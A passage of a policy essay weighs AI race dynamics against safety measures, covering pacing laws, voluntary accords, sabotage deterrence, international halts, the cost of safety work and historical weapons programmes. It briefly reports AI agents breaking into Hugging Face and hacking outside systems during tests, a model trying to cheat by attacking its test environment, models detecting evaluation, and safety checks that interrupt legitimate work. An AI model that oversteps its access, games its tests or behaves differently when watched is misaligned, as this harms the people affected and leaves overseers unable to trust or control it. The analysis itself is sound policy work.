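Two countries could both understand that a race would be terrible and still end up in one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma" instead. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which for one of the countries are:

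| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table fits their explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair, and the figures here follow that reading.)

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect inspections could keep the peace. Each side needs less certainty that the other will hold back if a race would be worse.

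The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were 12, racing would be better at any level of trust, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So a government that would rather race alone than see both sides hold back does not face a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman can reply that a government can choose to race but can't choose a clean victory, because racing risks war, loss of control and tyranny. Suppose a clean victory is worth 12, mutual restraint 10 and failure nothing. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint only if the chance of a clean victory is above 83%, which requires about a 94% chance of avoiding each of the three risks. A government that strongly wanted to win alone could still prefer restraint if it was realistic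 about those odds.

But governments act on the odds they believe in. A leader who dismisses an AI takeover as a hoax, as Trump did in September, will see little reason to give up a chance of winning. The danger to democracy may not deter such a leader either, because extra power at home harms citizens much more obviously than it harms the leader. And companies have commercial reasons to race even if their governments would rather they didn't.

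### Three dangers, and the case for stopping alone

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end in defeat, war or loss of control. A country that slows down may also be defeated, but they question whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. An American sprint might therefore push China into racing in earnest.

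This is plausible but hard to confirm. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public, and a secret programme might look much the same from outside. Abiri describes a more competitive China, whose president said in 2018 that it must "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. But that could mean ordinary industrial rivalry rather than a race to build superintelligence first.

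A race could raise the risk of war even if nobody planned an attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. For the plan to work, China would have to let the United States pull ahead, then either accept American terms or lose a conflict with American losses that the public could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

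Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that one country should stop by itself. In Katzke and Futerman's table, holding back while the rival races is the worst result. They also give an example in which a well-informed United States builds superintelligence despite the danger. In the example, it believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control and endangering human survival, and that abstaining carries a 20% risk that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead because building carries the lower risk.

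The answer changes if the government thinks human extinction is much worse than foreign rule. If the whole 20% were a risk of Chinese domination, extinction would need to be only a little more than twice as bad as domination for abstaining to be the better choice. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, held an extreme version of this view. Discussing the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

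But a country can keep its safeguards without stopping AI development. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and to share what it learns, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization.

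Sharing alignment methods with China would be a harder decision than sharing warhead locks. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more powerful, but a better-aligned model also follows its owner's orders more reliably. American officials would have to decide whether helping China build more useful AI was better than leaving China with AI it might not be able to control.

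## Positions in between: lead with safeguards, slow down together, or deter

Many people who fear a Chinese lead in AI also fear what a rushed American programme might do. They propose options between racing without safeguards and stopping alone, and disagree mainly about whom to trust to restrain developers.

### Keeping the lead and slowing down by law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much from current models, and he believes an extra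 year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
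- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks.
- For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose specific levels.

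Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. To protect the lead, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and do more to prevent theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A 90-day waiting period would set a company back by less than 90 days, because it could keep using its older model. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, the older model does work that would have taken the new one 45 days, so the company loses 45 days. If the new model made research ten times faster, the company would lose 81. The six to nine months' lead that Sacks estimated in June would cover four to six waits if research speed doubled, but only two or three if it rose tenfold, unless Chinese laboratories slowed down too. The wait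 therefore causes the most delay when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants it.

Amodei's plan also asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This reaction was predictable. Amodei could drop the chip controls to win China over, but they are why he is confident that America can risk slowing down.

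Sacks had told the leading companies to slow down without waiting for a law, and Anthropic has slowed down slightly. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Competition probably explains much of that difference. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. They didn't ask the government to use those tools yet, and the signatories don't all agree that it should. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate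 pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of small custom models cannot (exchange reported in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. The column also objects that Anthropic's investors fund many AI safety groups, and that Amodei named METR, which Sacks says has ties to those investors,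 as a suitable evaluator.

Part of this criticism is wrong. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so a small firm adapting a modest model for an insurance office would be exempt. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, which answers Townhall's complaint that his September essay ignored liability.

But a new competitor would face the full costs as soon as it reached the frontier. Regulators would also need advice from the few people who understand these models, many of whom likely have ties to the companies. Exempting small developers also carries a risk, since anyone can download some small models and remove their safeguards. A law that covered those models would be more complete, but it would come much closer to imposing the burden that Sacks describes.

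Some safety advocates worry instead that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that evaluators already working inside the laboratories aren't getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. Amodei's plan needs a regulator with the knowledge and independence to refuse a model, and the United States doesn't have one yet.

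### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred promises from AI companies over a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

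The signatories agreed on four layers of control. A company first monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks the controls again, and a committee of independent directors receives both sets of reports.

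National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, what auditors must test, or whether anyone must publish the results. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. No agency supervises the accord, and there are no penalties for breaking it, although Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, and in the economic model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it does nothing to slow the race.

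It also relies on executives to act on bad news. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but it would have had to hear about them and be willing to delay a valuable product.

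Still, companies can start voluntary audits at once, while Congress may take years to pass a law. Auditors would also gain experience that could inform a later law, and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei signed the accord and called it "a start". Whether it leads to anything further depends on Washington, where Sacks has presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

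### Safety as a condition of sale

A government can demand more when it is the customer. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but also to require reliability in their contracts. Two former officials assess the memo separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). One of them, Vinh Nguyen, was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. According to Nguyen, a system must work as required, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow its commander's intent and remain controllable if it drifts. The agencies will build a test range and do their own evaluations.

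Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards, a change from Hegseth's January memo. But Trump, like Hegseth, objects to companies limiting how the military may use their models, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly impose such limits. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

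NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from disabling or substantially changing a system in service without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason not to let a contractor switch off its weapons during a battle. But the developer may be the first to discover that a model is dangerous, so the rule makes it more important that the military can recognise a fault and shut the system down itself.

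Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds the memo's language on accountability sensible but doubts that people will trust this administration to apply it. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is one reason for doubt. The board could hardly overrule the president openly, but the Pentagon might still decide that very little testing is enough. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main protections into law.

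Even strict enforcement would cover only what the government buys. A model could escape its developer's control during training, or a criminal gang could steal it, before any purchasing officer had a chance to reject it.

### Winning by using AI well

Reliability also matters if countries are competing mainly over who makes the best use of AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared three industrial revolutions in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) and found that the countries that gained most were those that spread a broadly useful technology through their whole economy, even when a rival led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated modern chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, helped by its many mechanical engineers and wide use of machine tools. For AI, this would suggest training large numbers of people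 to apply it and worrying less about who currently has the best model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, much as factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. They favour spending more on resilience, such as better cyber defences, and are sceptical of plans to keep AI in a few hands.

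If they are right, a lead of a few months is worth too little to justify dropping safeguards. Unreliable systems could even slow a country down by making hospitals and power companies reluctant to use them. Naam found that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, which gives their view some support.

It fits military and intelligence uses less well. A spy agency with the best hacking model could do great damage with a small staff, even if the rest of the economy changed slowly. Ding's evidence is also about economic power over decades, and none of the technologies in those cases could do the research and reorganisation needed to spread itself, as AI eventually might.

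### Deterrence by sabotage

Better training for its engineers would do little to reassure a government that expected a rival to build superintelligence soon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that such a government deter its rival by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

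Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter any state from trying. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruined a training run, then attack the power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree in advance on what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. Katzke and Futerman count sabotage among the dangers of a race, whereas this proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to prevent one.

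The strategy has two other parts. One is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by guarding models' weights, building safeguards into them, and tracking advanced chips much as governments track nuclear material. The other is to stay competitive, for instance by making more chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan. A country following this advice would keep developing AI but would not try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

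All this assumes that states can see what their rivals are doing and are able to interfere. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep criminals out, yet weak enough to let rival governments spy on them and sabotage them. Amodei's tighter protection for weights could upset that balance. So could cheaper training, because a project that no longer needed many thousands of advanced chips would be easier to hide. It is also uncertain whether governments would believe the threats or could carry them out without starting a war.

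### An international halt

Barnett and Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather have states agree to stop than threaten one another. They want governments to begin by building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor dangerous AI work and shut it down everywhere. The companies' employees requested something similar. Even people who doubt that AI will escape control might want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism.

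MIRI's second step goes much further than most of those employees would. Governments would use the Off Switch to impose a worldwide halt on frontier AI until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher believe loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon. For anyone who agrees, a 90-day wait is far too short. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may reasonably refuse to give up decades of medical and economic progress and prefer Amodei's plan.

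Others would ban or limit superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw it permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want companies to prove their safeguards work before each further step.

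A ban in the United States alone would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. An international ban would have to catch secret projects year after year, while better chips and training methods allowed those projects to be smaller. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits. Aschenbrenner's worry that countries would cheat is a serious objection. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect inspections could keep the peace at first, governments would change over several decades, and a later one might prefer to try to win the AI race.

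## How much speed safety measures cost

Amodei thinks the United States has room to slow down, while Sacks thinks that waiting for government approval could let China take the lead. Much of their disagreement is about how much time, computing power or performance a developer gives up for safety measures. In 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures on this, but they chose what to measure, and outsiders can check very little of it.

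### Computing power and staff

In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

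If Anthropic had spent that 6% on making its models more capable instead, a year's progress would have arrived only about three weeks sooner, even if research had sped up in proportion. If the true share were 12%, the gain would be about six weeks. Both estimates favor the speed-first view, because research also depends on good ideas and on experiments that take time no matter how many chips a company has.

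Computing power is an incomplete measure because some safety research relies more on experts than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Figures for staff and spending are harder to find. Anthropic's prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no spending figure, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. Counting published papers doesn't help much either, because companies rarely publish the work that makes their frontier models more capable, as a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out.

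Monitoring takes more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing power at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer could do about 17% less of the monitored work. At Anthropic, false alarms seem to cause little extra delay. Its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by research and engineering agents in August, and staff reviewed about 50 urgent cases a week.

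These slowdowns come from the safeguards companies use now, which may be far too weak for more capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses rules that would encourage companies to use safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. If controlling advanced AI required methods like that, they would slow development enormously, and a country that used them alone could quickly fall behind.

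### Pauses and delayed releases

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this part of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's next model, Astra, might be able to break into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI halted any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

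OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra to a small group of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and promised paying subscribers access within days. Astra later got the top score in the October tests of scientific work mentioned earlier, so the delay did not leave OpenAI far behind.

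Weak safeguards caused much of this lost time. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", and it did much of that work in a hurry after the break-in. Better isolation beforehand would also have taken engineers' time, but the company might not have had to stop training to add it.

Other delays have ranged from weeks to months. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with public weights a week before its planned release to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back another model after poor results in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

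Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In an essay quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also called the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead.

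Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's training delay shows much restraint. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and it released new models in September and November as usual. But Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

A delay that sets a company back may barely reduce its country's lead. While Anthropic postponed its training run, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. The national lead depends on whichever American company is furthest ahead, so it shrinks only if that company slows down and no other American company takes its place. A law that delayed every company could shrink the lead, so the length of a compulsory delay matters more than the length of a voluntary one.

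How much a safety measure slows a country also depends on which activity the government delays. *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) describes a White House framework that would give officials up to 30 days to review certain frontier models before wider release. During the review, the developer could keep training its next model, and the government could already be using the new one. The company could lose up to a month of sales without any delay to military or intelligence use. A 30-day ban on training would slow the country much more.

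AI companies can release a product late in Europe without having developed it slowly. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by four American companies between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. Regulation was the likely main cause in 56 of 68 cases, but those rules mostly protected personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, though regulators could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

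Even so, British users never had to wait for the highest-ranked model. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of one top model, Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers got access when Americans did. These rules inconvenienced customers, but the figures contain little evidence that they slowed the companies' research.

### Safeguards that make AI more useful

Some safety work improves the product. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train versions of GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original. The extra training made the model worse at some standard tests,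 such as translation, but mixing in some of the original kind of training removed most of the loss.

OpenAI's Astra is a more recent example. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, although it was much better at hacking. A military or a bank would pay more for a model that stays within its orders, because staff would not have to watch every step.

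Limits on misuse are more likely to interfere with users' work. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could also interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence and long tasks. It didn't say how often this happened.

| Measure | Main cost | Effect on usefulness |
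|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions and respect limits | Some computing power | Usually an improvement |
| Monitoring AI agents | About 20% of the computing power watched, at OpenAI | People can delegate more, with some interruptions |
| Limits on misuse | Lost sales and refusals of honest requests | Worse for some users |
| Guarding the weights | Engineers' time and less convenient research | Little, but it protects the lead |
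| Waiting periods | Time | None, unless people use the time to find and fix faults |

Market pressure will therefore produce some safety without any law, but, like learning from use, it mostly fixes faults that people notice. Sales departments see tests for rare or hidden failures only as a delay, even though these tests may matter most to a country's security.

### China's security assessments

Chinese companies also lose time to safety rules. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August. Abiri puts the delay at roughly six months and attributes it to the government's compulsory security assessment. But the new rules took effect only on 15 August, so Baidu spent most of that time waiting for the government to finish writing them.

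Approvals then came quickly. Eleven companies had been approved by 4 September, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 AI services. Abiri concludes that most leading models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. But these totals don't show how long a typical application takes, and the first companies to pass had probably been preparing for months.

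Under the national standard in force since November 2025, a company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, so passing is weak evidence that a model wouldn't help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

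The assessment applies only to services for the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without an assessment. China's rules are therefore good evidence that a government can check hundreds of products without stopping an industry, but they don't show how much serious tests for dangerous abilities would slow AI development.

### What other industries can show

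Abiri argues, mostly with evidence from outside AI, that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation. The British financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. Companies in the sandbox received authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed testing attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chooses which companies take part, so some of the difference may come from picking good ones. The 40% is also relative to the regulator's normal process, and a company that needed no authorisation would have been faster still.

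The evidence on drugs has the same weakness. After a 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and later laws added further reforms, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. That shows how much time a better-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can save. But a ten-month review that delayed frontier AI development would use up the entire six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks estimated.

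Environmental rules have encouraged some valuable inventions. California required carmakers to sell vehicles with no exhaust emissions, which helped Tesla grow. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb, which combined the results of many studies. It found mixed results, with benefits more likely for a region or country than for a single company, so it does not prove Abiri's claim that such rules consistently promote innovation. The car example suggests that rules can steer inventors towards whatever the government demands. A demand for safer AI might well produce better safety methods, but there is no reason to expect it to produce more powerful hacking tools.

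The evidence Abiri presents as specific to AI is thin. The survey in which 57% of large investors said that clear regulation would drive growth was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to approve outside data for AI by 58%. This usefully saves time on paperwork, but paperwork is only a small part of building a frontier model.

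Abiri also accepts that bad regulation can be very expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs. The comparisons with other industries are good evidence against the claim that all regulation cripples innovation. But they can't show that testing frontier models would be free, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures suggest that it isn't.

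### The R-16 explosion

Weapons engineers have faced the same choice between speed and caution, and we know how their programmes ended. In 1960 the Soviet Union urgently wanted a better long-range missile than its R-7, which took hours to prepare and could fly from only a few launch pads. The new R-16 used fuels that ignited on contact with each other and that crews could store in the missile for longer, but the fuels were poisonous and corrosive. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted the first flight before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November.

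On 23 October an electrical fault damaged the fuelled missile on its launch pad in Kazakhstan. Draining and refurbishing it would probably have taken weeks, so officials decided to repair it where it stood. The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, workers reset a control device while the missile's batteries were connected. The second-stage engine fired into the full fuel tanks beneath it. The fire killed Nedelin and at least 73 others, and some estimates of the total exceed 120.

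The next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, 101 days later. A shortcut meant to save a few weeks had instead set the programme back more than three months and killed many experienced engineers and officers. The programme recovered, and the missile entered service late that year. The most useful precaution would have been to send away everyone who did not need to be near the missile. That was most of the people there, and it would have saved their lives without delaying the launch.

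### Polaris

The US Navy's Polaris missile shows that a crash programme can make a country safer. The Navy began the programme at the end of 1956, hoping to have missiles at sea by 1963. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the Navy brought the target date forward to 1960. To save time, shipbuilders cut open an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for 16 missiles. The Navy also accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first missile instead of the 1,500 it had wanted, and increased the range later.

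USS George Washington left on the first Polaris patrol on 15 November 1960. Soviet forces had little hope of finding submerged submarines, so a surprise attack could no longer destroy all of America's nuclear weapons. American leaders also had less reason to launch in a hurry during a crisis. Supporters of the speed-first view can fairly cite this as a case where speed brought a lasting gain in security.

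The Navy accepted a shorter range to finish the missile sooner, but it kept testing. Most of the early test flights failed, and engineers used what they learned to correct the design. A halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 prevented the warhead's designers from proving a safer design, so they added a wire to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. A motor was meant to pull the wire out before use, but in the mid-1960s inspectors found that the wires became brittle and could break. Perhaps three-quarters of one version's warheads would have failed.

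Polaris may still have deterred the Soviet Union, because Soviet leaders didn't know that it might not work. American leaders didn't know either, and they relied on it for several years. The lack of testing made the weapon both less safe and less useful, because the designers had to rely on a makeshift safety device that they couldn't test properly.

### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which led the reactor to lose power. The submarine then couldn't force enough water out of its tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air pipes. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first.

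During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard had used sound waves to test 145 of the roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints. About 14% of those tested fell below the standard. Despite this warning, the shipyard left the other joints untested and kept closer to its schedule.

The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme in 1963. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and help it surface after flooding. Builders must keep evidence of the materials, work and tests for each of these parts, and inspectors check the evidence before they certify the submarine. Certification was slow at first, and by some accounts it helped stretch a typical overhaul from nine months to as much as three years. The Navy also limited how deep submarines could dive until they were certified.

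No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever sunk at sea. Comparing this record with losses since 1945 is fairer than the comparison the Navy often makes, with the 16 submarines it lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, because many of those were primitive early vessels. The Navy lost three submarines in the roughly 18 years from 1945 until the Thresher sank. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now, but it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank with 99 people aboard in May 1968. The Navy had shortened the Scorpion's last overhaul and postponed some of its SUBSAFE work, although nobody has established why it sank.

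Better designs and training must explain part of the improvement, but the record is still impressive, and the United States kept a powerful submarine fleet throughout. SUBSAFE worked partly because its engineers knew what they were trying to prevent and could inspect a pipe joint for cracks. AI developers have no equally reliable way to check for misalignment. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that models may detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to judge whether they are safe. The SUBSAFE approach would be easier to apply to securing model weights and isolating test systems, where engineers already know much better what to check.

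## How long a technological lead lasts

Skipping a safeguard may save a country a few weeks or months. The value of that time depends on how long the country then stays ahead and what it can do in the meantime. The best-documented case of a technological lead is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb sooner than American officials had expected. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the most probable date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, were much more accurate, warning in 1944 that a country with good scientists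 and enough resources could catch up in three or four years.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, came with a British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on similar information, so Soviet scientists could check one account against the other. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one. Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party, but British officials cleared him and the Americans accepted that clearance without investigating him themselves, although doing so would hardly have delayed the project.

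Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first test would have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before the CIA's most probable date. Soviet scientists also had their own design, which they tested in 1951 and which was lighter than the copied American one and nearly twice as powerful. Their slowest job was finding uranium and turning it into plutonium, which they had to do themselves even with stolen designs. They also learned legally which methods had worked, because the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945.

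The next American lead, in hydrogen bombs, was shorter. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. It weighed about 80 tons, so no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy in the same way, and in November 1955 it dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts. Fuchs probably made little difference this time, because the early American design he had described didn't work.

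The nuclear monopoly gave the United States only a limited advantage. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. The Soviet Union still imposed communist governments on eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The American arsenal did not reach a few hundred bombs until 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Truman's government was also unwilling to start a war to preserve the monopoly.

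The lead still brought gains. The United States could shrink its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million while the Soviet army stayed large, and the bomb may have discouraged an attack on western Europe. But even with a weapon that could destroy a city, four years was too short to build a large arsenal and use it to dictate terms.

### The gap between American and Chinese AI

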